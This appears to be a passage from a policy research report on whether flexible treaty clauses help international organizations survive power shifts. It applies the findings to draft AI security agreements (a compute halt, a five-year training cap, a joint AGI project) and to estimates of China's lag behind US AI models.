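The coffee agreements, Intelsat and the Antarctic Treaty all gave rising states more influence, at least for a time. But a few cases can't show whether flexible agreements generally last longer than rigid ones. Several studies comparing large numbers of international organizations support part of the theory about why states write flexible terms, but they find little evidence that such terms help an organization survive.

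### Vetoes and exit clauses as substitutes

To explain why weak states join organizations that stronger states will dominate, *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, 2024) argues that weak states ask for protection before they join, either a veto or a right to leave.

Suppose a small state gains 20 a year from membership under an organization's first policies. The larger members later outvote it and adopt policies that impose a loss of 30 a year on it, leaving it 10 a year worse off than if it had never joined. A veto would have let it block the change. With a right to leave, it would do so once the loss passed 20, so members that want to keep it must keep the loss below that. The exit clause is again a kind of insurance, as in Helfer's account, but here it protects against the other members' votes. According to The Loop, an adviser to the US State Department similarly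 argued that small countries' right to withdraw from the IMF "acts as a brake" on the larger ones.

In a working-paper version of the study, Daßler and colleagues compared the founding treaties of 264 organizations, nearly all from the seven decades after 1945:

| How members decide | Organizations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimously | 94 | 39 | 41 percent |
| By majority, with one vote each | 122 | 70 | 57 percent |
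| By weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77 percent |

Exit clauses remain less common under unanimity after controlling for an organization's subject and how unequal its founders' power was. The estimated chance of an exit clause is then about 40 percent under unanimity and almost 70 percent otherwise. Exit clauses are also more common where the founders' power was more unequal. The difference between voting rules suggests that states worry about being outvoted as well as about outside shocks, since a desire for protection from shocks alone should not depend on the voting rule.

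As the working paper acknowledges, this finding does not show that one rule causes the other, because founders choose both at the same time. It also describes the rules states write at the beginning, not how those rules perform thirty years later.

The Loop also reports that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely, a finding from *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), a study of withdrawals by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. This fits the theory, since a credible threat to leave can win concessions without anyone leaving, but it would also fit if the clauses had no effect. There are probably exceptions. Daßler and colleagues, for example, think the EU's exit clause made it easier for Britain to leave.

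A power shift may also change how states use exit clauses. A founder that once granted one to reassure weaker members can use it to leave when it loses votes. The Loop therefore suggests special penalties for powerful members that leave. A founder would be most likely to accept these penalties at the start, when it doesn't expect to want to leave.

### Which organizations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) traced 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. Of these, 218 (39 percent) had ceased to exist by 2015. They lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within two decades. Members replaced 61 with a successor, dissolved 58, merged 40 into other bodies and let 48 lapse through inactivity.

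Only four organizations ended because their founding treaties expired, but most organizations never had an expiry date, so the low count is weak evidence that such dates are safe. Judging the risk would require knowing how many fixed-term organizations reached the end of their term and were renewed.

Some types of organization died much more often than others. The study compares hazards, meaning the chance that an organization still alive at a given age will die at that age. European organizations had about seven times the hazard of global ones, and African and American ones about six times. Having ten more members was associated with a hazard about 27 percent lower. Technical and scientific bodies had a hazard about 40 percent lower than economic ones. Security organizations did worst, with a hazard almost 80 percent higher than that of economic bodies when mergers and replacements are left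 out.

Successful organizations attract members, so a large membership may be a result of success. The First World War allows a cleaner comparison, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni could count members before it began. Of 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 16 died during the war or in the decade after it. The survivors had averaged 14 members before the war, while those that died had averaged 7. Nine of the 12 European organizations died, compared with 4 of the 25 global ones. Both security organizations died.

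Two of the European survivors were the commissions that controlled shipping on the Rhine and the Danube. They had their own vessels and issued binding regulations, services that governments could not easily replace. After the war, the victors expelled Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from the Danube commission. They moved the Rhine commission's headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg and readmitted France. Both organizations outlasted a large power shift, but only because the winners changed the membership, and the rules did not protect the founders that had lost the war.

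The study's evidence on entry rules is less clear. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that organizations open to all states survive better than those that restrict membership, and the wartime figures support this. But most open organizations are also global, and in the statistical model that separates the two traits, restricted membership seems to be associated with a lower risk of ceasing to exist.

### A direct test of flexible terms

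*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) tested whether flexibility itself helps organizations survive. The study drew a sample of 150 from 534 organizations, representing different regions and subjects, and added a few prominent bodies such as the UN. By 2014, 36 had ceased to exist, 16 had been replaced by a successor, 9 had become part of another body and 89 still existed.

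One study coded four kinds of flexibility in each founding treaty: a right to withdraw, an amendment procedure or expiry date, loosely worded aims, and majority decisions. None of the first three had a statistically significant effect on survival, and neither did a combined score.

These results are too imprecise to rule out a large effect. For the combined score, the estimates are compatible with flexible terms cutting the hazard of death by more than half or tripling it. This is partly because there were only 36 deaths, and partly because most founding treaties are similar, with only about a quarter lacking a withdrawal or an amendment clause. The coding also treats an expiry date and an ordinary amendment procedure as the same, although their default outcomes are very different, and it has no category for votes that follow a formula.

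Organizations that used majority voting were at first more likely to die than those that required consensus, but less likely after about 13 years, by the study's estimates. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable voting coalitions take time to form. If so, founders that want majority voting to help an organization survive their own loss of power should introduce it well before that loss.

Staff size was the best predictor of survival. Depending on the model, organizations with more than 50 permanent employees had a hazard of death 77 to 90 percent lower than smaller ones. Only four large organizations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the commission that oversaw the occupied Rhineland, the Soviet bloc's economic council and a body for computing policy.

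A large staff can help an organization when its strongest member turns against it. After the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency persuaded other governments to pledge more. UNESCO's staff also led the response when the United States stopped paying in 2011.

This effect is probably exaggerated. Debre and Dijkstra lacked exact staff numbers for a third of the sample, mostly organizations that had failed. They coded an organization as small when they found no sign of a large staff in other sources. An obscure organization that died young could therefore count as small because nobody had written about it. Powerful states may also give large staffs to the organizations they most want to keep.

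The study offers even less evidence about power shifts. The distribution of power among members had no significant effect on survival. But Debre and Dijkstra measured power with a general index that includes population, steel production and military spending, which would not have reflected Europe's progress in satellites. They also entered flexibility and power into the model separately, so they did not test whether flexible terms matter more when power is shifting, which is what a founder would want to know.

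### When the death of an organization is not a failure

An organization can end without having failed. The GATT counts as a failure in Debre and Dijkstra's data because the WTO replaced it, although members kept most of its rules and added to them. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organizations that had ended and found that successors took over legal arrangements or assets from 21 of them. For states facing a power shift, replacing an organization may be the easiest way to change its terms.

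Debre and Dijkstra find that members are more likely to replace an organization when their preferences, measured by votes in the UN General Assembly, diverge. The hazard of replacement was about 80 percent lower for organizations with strong procedures for settling disputes or enforcing decisions. This could mean that strong institutions are worth keeping, or that they are harder for dissatisfied members to replace.

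An organization can survive without doing much. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African body, stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed only in 2012. An organization may also keep working while its terms reflect its members' actual power less and less. The UN Security Council counts as having survived, but it has never admitted a new rising state as a permanent member.

Withdrawals, too, are an imperfect sign that an organization will die. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave. But an organization tends to survive when its region's dominant state leaves, and many of these states return, often after reforms. Dominant states may mostly threaten to leave organizations that they expect to last and want to change.

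### Explanations that do not depend on flexible clauses

Some scholars think that what an organization does matters more than its rules. In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), Lipscy argues that institutions adjust when their members have good alternatives. Governments can set up a new development bank fairly easily, so an existing one has to compete for their support. A lender for financial emergencies is harder to replace because it needs to cover many countries and have very large reserves. Its dominant members can therefore put off sharing control for longer.

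The IMF and the World Bank are useful to compare because they have similar voting rules and nearly the same members. Under Lipscy's theory, the World Bank should adjust more easily. But according to Kaya's figures for 2008 to 2010, Brazil, China and India turned more of their growth into votes at the IMF than at the World Bank. Intelsat also fits the theory awkwardly. The United States gave up its majority there in 1971, when the Europeans were expected to build their own communications satellites and a rocket powerful enough to launch them, but had not yet built either.

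If Lipscy is broadly right, an automatic formula is most useful where outside options are poor. A rising state with good outside options can often get better terms by threatening to leave, but one without them has little leverage and depends on what the founder agreed to earlier.

Zangl and three co-authors find in *Imperfect Adaptation* (2016) that the WTO and the IMF both adjusted to rising powers, but only partly. They explain how far the institutions adjusted by whether a rising state could credibly threaten to undermine them. Kruck and Zangl cite an example from 2012, when China threatened to stop helping the IMF contain the financial crisis and obtained more even-handed monitoring of members' economies. At the WTO, Brazil and India joined the small group that negotiates the main compromises, which required no change to the treaty text.

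The 2020 framework by Kruck and Zangl adds three ways to get new terms besides threats, and either side can use them. The first is co-optation, the exchange of privileges for support described earlier. China, for example, offered the Arctic Council practical and material help in return for observer status. The second is shaming the defenders of the old rules, as Brazil did in 2001 when the United States opposed looser patent rules for essential medicines. The third is persuading them that a change would benefit everyone, which is how the United States has tried to get its NATO allies to spend more on defense.

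Shaming and persuasion do not require an outside option, so they may help a state that would lose too much by leaving. Threats can win a larger share but make talks more likely to fail. Kruck and Zangl also warn that a government may treat an offer of co-optation as a threat and respond in a way that makes matters worse.

Design can still matter under all three accounts. A review clause gives a rising state an occasion to threaten, trade or persuade, and a withdrawal clause makes its threats more credible. But the accounts also suggest that a clause's effects depend on which states can use it.

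### The selection problem

States do not choose flexible terms at random. If they choose them mainly where they expect trouble, flexible agreements will look fragile even if the flexibility helps them last.

Comparing overall failure rates can make flexible terms look harmful even when they help, if rivals adopt them more often than friendly states do. Suppose there are 200 agreements, half among friendly states and half among rivals. With rigid terms, 10 percent of the friendly agreements and 50 percent of the rivals' agreements would fail within twenty years. With flexible terms, 5 and 40 percent would. If 80 of the rivals' agreements are flexible but only 20 of the friendly ones are, 33 of the 100 flexible agreements will fail, compared with 18 of the 100 rigid ones.

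The bias can also favor flexible terms. Suppose these terms have no effect, but friendly states find them easier to accept, so that 80 of the friendly agreements and 20 of the rivals' agreements are flexible. Then 18 flexible agreements will fail, compared with 42 rigid ones, and the flexible terms will wrongly appear very effective.

Both patterns are plausible. Koremenos found that states facing uncertainty tend to limit an agreement's duration, while Copelovitch and Putnam found that states with earlier agreements also tend to do so. A researcher can try to correct for these influences by modeling how governments choose terms, as Kucik and Reinhardt did for antidumping laws. But the correction works only if the model captures why governments chose those terms, and governments rarely record how much trouble they expected.

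A better test would compare similar organizations with and without a given clause as they go through the same power shift. It would measure whether members agreed on new terms as well as whether the organization survived. There may never be enough comparable cases, because lasting shifts are rare and each affects many organizations at once. A hundred organizations that go through the same shift provide much less evidence than a hundred separate shifts would.

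### Objections to the rational design project

The selection problem arises because states choose their terms deliberately, as the rational design project assumes. In *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), published in the project's special issue, Wendt questioned how much that assumption explains. States may copy a familiar form or choose what seems legitimate, and even when they calculate, earlier events have shaped what they want.

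Wendt also objects that a theory of why states chose certain rules in the past does not show negotiators which rules will work in the future. Negotiators need evidence about how well institutions perform, and they have to decide what the institution should achieve. The project's editors replied in their closing article that rational design looks forward, because governments choose rules for the results they expect. This answers Wendt only in part, because those expectations can be wrong. The studies of organizational death are an attempt to supply the missing evidence, but so far they do not show that governments' confidence in flexible clauses is justified.

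Duffield, in *The Limits of "Rational Design"* (2003), argued that the project defined institutions too narrowly, overlooked important differences among them and considered too few causes. Koremenos and Snidal replied in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003) that they had kept the framework deliberately simple so that others could test and then extend it. That is a reasonable defense of a first step, but the importance of staff gives Duffield's criticism some support, because the project's five dimensions capture staff only indirectly, under centralization.

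### How strong the evidence is for each feature

The ratings below describe the strength of the evidence that a feature helps an agreement survive a lasting power shift. "Suggestive" means the feature appears to have helped in at least one well-documented case. "Weak" means the support is only indirect. No feature has strong evidence, which would require comparing many agreements during such shifts.

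| Feature | Best evidence for it | Main doubt | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | Countries with antidumping mechanisms were more likely to join the WTO and accepted tighter tariff limits | It suspends an obligation but cannot settle a lasting change | Weak |
| Expiry date | Coffee producers redistributed quotas three times | The naval treaties and New START ended without a replacement | Suggestive |
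| Review clause | Intelsat's members replaced the terms that gave the United States a majority | Reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IMF quotas have often changed little | Suggestive |
| Votes that follow a formula automatically | Intelsat kept its founder for 28 years as American votes fell | One case, in a growing market with little to cheat about | Suggestive |
| Rules that let new members earn a say | The Antarctic Treaty gave several rising powers the same veto as its founders | Existing members can block newcomers | Suggestive |
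| Withdrawal clause | It is more common where weak states lack a veto, so it may help persuade them to join | No measurable effect on survival, and a declining founder can use it too | Weak |
| Majority voting | It goes with better survival after about 13 years | Higher risk in the early years, and no test during power shifts | Weak |
| Large permanent staff | It goes with much better survival in a sample of 150 organizations | Strong states may give large staffs to the organizations they value, and there is no test during power shifts | Weak for power shifts, moderate for survival in general |

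## What draft AI agreements say about duration, exit, votes and membership

A state or coalition that leads in AI could use its lead to set up security arrangements meant to outlast it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains a related idea, though it is more about getting ahead of dangerous AI systems than about one state's lead over another. Drexler argues that people could have very capable AI services, such as automated research and engineering, before anyone builds superintelligent agents with goals of their own. If they used those services to prepare strong defenses in time, the world could withstand dangerous agents that appeared later.

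In later writing that deals more directly with rivalry, Drexler argues that advanced AI could give rivals so much more to share that they would gain far more from cooperating than from fighting over shares. In the two-state example, a larger surplus lets a fixed split survive a larger shift in power. But advanced AI may also increase what each state could get alone, in which case the surplus might not grow.

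### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed on very little. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they decided to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The American statement calls the subject of the dialogue "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). It is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

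Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, the two leaders agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work.

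None of this is a treaty limiting AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue comes "without a commitment to slow AI development". In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, sees such contacts as early steps. Its *Summary* (2026) describes a path on which the two countries first make a joint declaration, then open secure channels between senior officials, and only later negotiate limits that each can verify. The path would end in an AI security regime, an international agreement that limits, monitors or jointly controls dangerous AI development. Three recent drafts show what the clauses of such an agreement might look like.

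### A halt of unlimited duration, run by two states

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until that is safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Members would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some of the better models of 2025. They would also move all large groups of AI chips into facilities that inspectors can visit. The paper lists the loss of the American technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks.

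An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body that handles monitoring. Council members pay the whole regular budget. Inspectors from both countries must approve every medium-sized training run anywhere in the coalition. The council must also agree by consensus to short-notice inspections of suspected sites, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which both countries are explicitly expected to use under the draft.

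Other states can join the agreement, but it sets no test or formula for gaining a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues leave council membership to negotiation and expect it to reflect states' bargaining strength. In MIRI's summary, the council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two founders. A rising third power would need both founders' consent to get a seat, which would give it a veto.

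The amendment rules favor the founders too. Only the council can amend the main text, and an amendment takes effect as soon as all council members agree. Other members can only suggest changes. The United States and China could therefore jointly change every other member's obligations, and either could block an amendment however weak it had become. All members may attend a review conference every three years, but only the council can act on the conference's findings. Scher and colleagues argue that this rigidity protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

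The technical limits are easier to change. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, developers would need only a twenty-seventh as much by the first review conference, and a fixed limit would restrict little. The technical body may therefore propose new thresholds at any time. In an emergency, its director can change some of them immediately, for up to thirty days without the council's approval. These changes keep the limits up to date as the technology improves, but they do not redistribute control among the members.

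A different version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives every member a veto. Under its Article XIV, any member may propose an amendment, at least a third of the members must support considering it, and one negative vote defeats it. If the executive council recommends a change, it takes effect unless a member rejects it within 90 days. This rule would protect small states, but in a treaty with a hundred members, any one of them could block a correction that a power shift had made necessary.

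### Leaving without the chips

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has unlimited duration. A member can withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, which is the usual wording in arms control.

The state's obligations during those twelve months are much less usual. It must help the other members ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its advanced chipmaking equipment and every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside its territory, under control that the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would cover almost every serious AI data center. If credible evidence later shows that the former member is trying to build superintelligence, the others may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber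 or military attacks.

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for these terms. The first is that if one state left to race toward superintelligence, others might follow. The second is that an ordinary notice period may not be enough, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They acknowledge that the duty to give up equipment goes beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties.

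Readers of the draft have objected that no superpower would give up so much power without being able to take it back. In 1946, the Soviet Union refused an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. The reply is that a state would have no attractive alternative. Members would deny outsiders advanced chips and might disrupt their AI projects, so a government would have to choose between supervised access to AI and very little access. This answer is reasonable for most states but less convincing for the United States and China, because the coalition can't put much pressure on outsiders until both have joined.

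The clause also depends on the departing government's cooperation. A small state might comply, but if the United States or China refused to give up its chips, the other members could hardly force it to without risking war with a nuclear power. The draft also does not suspend a departing council member's veto, so that member could spend its last year blocking decisions about its own chips. The exit terms would probably restrain ordinary members much more than the two states whose departure would matter most.

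### A five-year limit with conditions to follow

An agreement to limit AI also needs a way to end or loosen the limits once they have achieved their purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for this, such as expert consensus that methods for making superintelligence safe work, but their treaty text makes none of them binding. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on this problem. It examines the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and several other agreements, and finds none that specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end.

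Finke imagines a five-year agreement among NATO's members and China that caps the computation used to train a model. At the start, the members would set up an organization to propose conditions for safely raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the members would have to agree to them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

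The two-stage plan borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before they accepted limits under the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. Limits begin immediately, and members later settle the conditions for relaxing them. Members keep the final decision because some governments worry more about AI than others, and an independent body might choose conditions that one side finds far too lax or too strict.

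Finke does not specify how the members would vote. If all of them had to agree, any one could block the new conditions. Finke therefore suggests a variation in which a chosen group of members decides for the rest, but does not say who would belong to it. The agreement "should end after 5 years", so it presumably lapses if the members can agree on neither conditions nor an extension. If so, the state that would do best without limits could demand the most in return for its consent. That state might be a founder that was still ahead or a rising state that had nearly caught up.

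Finke acknowledges that a known end date creates other problems. Companies that expect the cap to lapse could prepare for a burst of development, and everyone with a stake in the result would focus their lobbying on the renewal. A two-year extension is short enough to give a fast-rising state little reason to hold out for better terms. Finke does not say whether the members could use it more than once, which was the gap in New START.

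Withdrawal requires extraordinary events and four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a leading data center so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a data center for them, a member could give notice immediately and be free to exceed the cap just as the data center was finished. With twelve months' notice, the member would remain bound by the cap for another eight months while the outsider trained models.

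The two proposals differ on notice because they are meant to protect different states. Finke wants a member to be able to leave before an outsider overtakes it, whereas Scher and colleagues want the remaining members to have time to disarm the one that leaves. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause. Four months could be too long if construction gets faster, or unnecessarily short if members could reliably see an outsider's chips arriving.

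### A joint project with an American majority

The third draft would create an organization to build advanced AI instead of stopping it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. It has a summary and an appendix containing a treaty text in plain English.

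The project's founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that supply essential parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other states, including China, could join by buying equity, as could large companies. Members would need the project's approval and oversight to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Non-member states that also kept to the limit would be "in good standing" and receive part of the profits. Members would exclude other non-members from AI-related trade.

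The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. The project would reserve 10 percent for states in good standing and sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be allocated by equity, except that companies would get none. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, including when to release a model, whether to exclude an applicant and whether to amend the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes.

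If states bought all the equity for sale and every state voted, the nine founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, just over the two thirds needed to make a decision without anyone else. The United States would need 14.67 points more than its own 52, so if only founders supported it, it would need nearly all of them. Even if China bought the whole 23 percent and won over every state that held part of the 10 percent, they would have 33 percent, just too little to block a decision.

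These figures change if companies buy the equity, because their shares carry no votes and everyone else's count for more. It is also unclear whether states in good standing could vote with their 10 percent. The treaty text lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members could not vote. The table shows four possibilities.

| Who buys the 23 percent | Does the reserved 10 percent vote? | Total votes | American share of votes | Share of all nine founders |
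|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Yes | 100 | 52.0 percent | 67.0 percent |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5 percent | 87.0 percent |
| States | No | 90 | 57.8 percent | 74.4 percent |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6 percent | 100 percent |

In both cases where companies buy all the available equity, the United States alone reaches two thirds of the votes. It could then make every major decision and amend the treaty by itself. It reaches that threshold once companies hold 22 of the 23 points if the reserved 10 percent votes, or 12 points if it does not. If unsold equity carried no votes, the United States would also have this power on the first day, before the project had sold any equity. Drafters could prevent this by requiring two thirds of the total equity, including the part that cannot vote.

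MacAskill's summary also requires at least two thirds of the founders to consent to major decisions. The United States would therefore have to persuade five of the other eight, however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a decision. The treaty text in the appendix omits this requirement, so the smaller founders could lose their power over major decisions depending on who bought shares.

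The treaty is interim, like Intelsat's in 1964. Members must agree on definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether the project had reached AGI. The committee's independence would be important, because a member that liked the interim terms could keep them for years longer by denying that AGI had arrived.

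The draft has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its majority and could wait. The draft also lacks an annual adjustment of votes, the feature that reduced American control of Intelsat after 1973, so the American share would stay at 52 percent whatever happened to the country's AI industry or its use of the project's models. The draft has no exit clause either, so a member would normally have no right to leave under the Vienna Convention's presumption.

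MacAskill gives the United States a majority mainly to make the plan acceptable to it, since an American government might otherwise build AGI alone. The project would offer the United States money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, and MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before the talks begin. Their votes would reflect their leverage over the United States at signing. If the United States later learned to make the equipment itself, they would keep their votes but lose much of that leverage.

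### Shared shutdown controls and chips on foreign soil

A vote is of little use if the state that hosts the computers can ignore it. In his summary, MacAskill therefore proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has produced AGI. The appendix includes the location rule but not the kill switches or the divided models.

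Scher and colleagues list similar safeguards for their own agreement, though only as options that negotiators could add:

- **Mutual kill switches.** American and Chinese officials could install devices that let either country permanently shut off the other's large chip clusters.
- **Shared licenses.** New chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several countries, so a state that withdrew would find its chips disabled once the others stopped approving them.
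- **Third-country siting.** Members could place important AI facilities in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left.

All of these reduce what a state could get outside the agreement, as Ikenberry expects binding institutions to do. They may also ease the commitment problem, because a declining founder has more reason to believe a rising partner's promises if the founder can switch off that partner's chips. Finke's proposal assumes that no such controls exist, so members' main reason to comply is their reputation.

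A chip with a kill switch runs until someone acts, whereas a licensed chip stops unless other governments keep renewing its license. A license thus works like an expiry date and gives each licensor a regular chance to demand something in return. A switch that one government can use alone gives it a veto over everyone's computing, which it might use in an unrelated dispute or by mistake. Requiring several governments to act together would reduce that danger, but an offending state's allies could then protect it. Permanent shutdown is especially risky between two rivals, because each may fear that the other will use its switch first.

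Siting chips abroad needs less new technology, but it gives power to the host. A small host might give in to pressure from the state that owns the chips, and a strong one might keep them for itself. The electronic controls are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to resist secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be possible in months. None of the controls would work on chips that the other members did not know about, so those members would have to find the existing chips first.

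### The three drafts by feature

| Feature | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress toward superintelligence | Cap training until development is safer | Build AGI jointly |
| Founders | United States and China | NATO's members and China | United States and eight allies |
| Duration | Unlimited, with reviews every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Interim, with new terms due five years after AGI or by 2045 |
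| If members cannot agree on new terms | The old terms continue | The agreement presumably ends | Not specified |
| Who decides | The council, by consensus | The members, under a voting rule still to be chosen | Members by equity, with 52 percent for the United States |
| Amendment | Consensus of the council | Not specified | Two thirds of the votes |
| How newcomers gain a say | The council admits them | Not specified | States buy equity |
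| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances | Four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances | No clause |
| Chips of a state that leaves | Removed or made unusable | No special rule | No special rule |
| Shutdown controls | Optional additions | Assumed not to exist | Kill switches for all founders, in the summary only |

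## How the design features perform when an AI leader's advantage shrinks

None of the three drafts changes votes or benefits automatically when one member catches up with another. A member could catch up in AI well before a treaty's first review, because the two leading countries are only months apart.

### How far China trails the United States

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of model capability. By that index, every model at the frontier from 2023 through 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

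Most measurements of the gap from 2026 are lower. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), tested GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It found the model about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December and about as good at hacking as one from February. Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier models of its kind. But in May, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind. A fair estimate for 2026 is therefore four to eight months.

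How much of the American lead remains depends heavily on the skill being tested. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a corporate network, the same model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee concluded that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Their main example is a Z.ai model that matched an American one from five months earlier, a gap only slightly under six months.

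Converting test scores into months is also hard because companies release models at intervals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to measure the lag. Suppose the best American model scored 140 in January, its successor scored 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind the January model, 5 months behind the July model, and 8 months behind a straight line between them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its index. But at the average rate since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months.

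Other reports give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 percent, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Stanford University figure of 2.7 percent. A treaty drafter can't make much use of either figure without knowing how long the leader took to gain the last 3 percent.

Observers also disagree about which way the gap will move. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the gap to stay at three to six months, because Chinese companies spend about a quarter as much on AI chips.

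Part of this dispute is about copying. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, but analysts also credit more efficient methods for the companies' progress. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) covers both views. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies could do with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. They are more interested in how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. That number would be more useful for a treaty that limits training, but nobody has measured it.

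### A twelve-month lead that halves every year

This scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. It returns to the two states that produce 100 a year together. The founder starts with a twelve-month lead, which halves every year, and the treaty gives it 70 percent of both the benefits and the votes. With a twelve-month lead, the founder could get 55 alone and its partner 15, as before. With no lead, each could get 35 alone. Between those two points, the outside options change in proportion to the lead.

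The table compares a single review after five years with yearly recalculation. Only the timing differs, because the states are assumed to split the surplus equally at the review and at each yearly update. In the last column, no share may change by more than 5 a year.

| Year | Founder's lead | Outside options (founder, partner) | Partner's share, five-year review | Partner's share, recalculated yearly | Partner's share, yearly with a cap |
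|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 55, 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 6 months | 45, 25 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | 3 months | 40, 30 | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 37.5, 32.5 | 30 | 47.5 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 weeks | 36.3, 33.8 | 30 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 11 days | 35.6, 34.4 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 49.4 |

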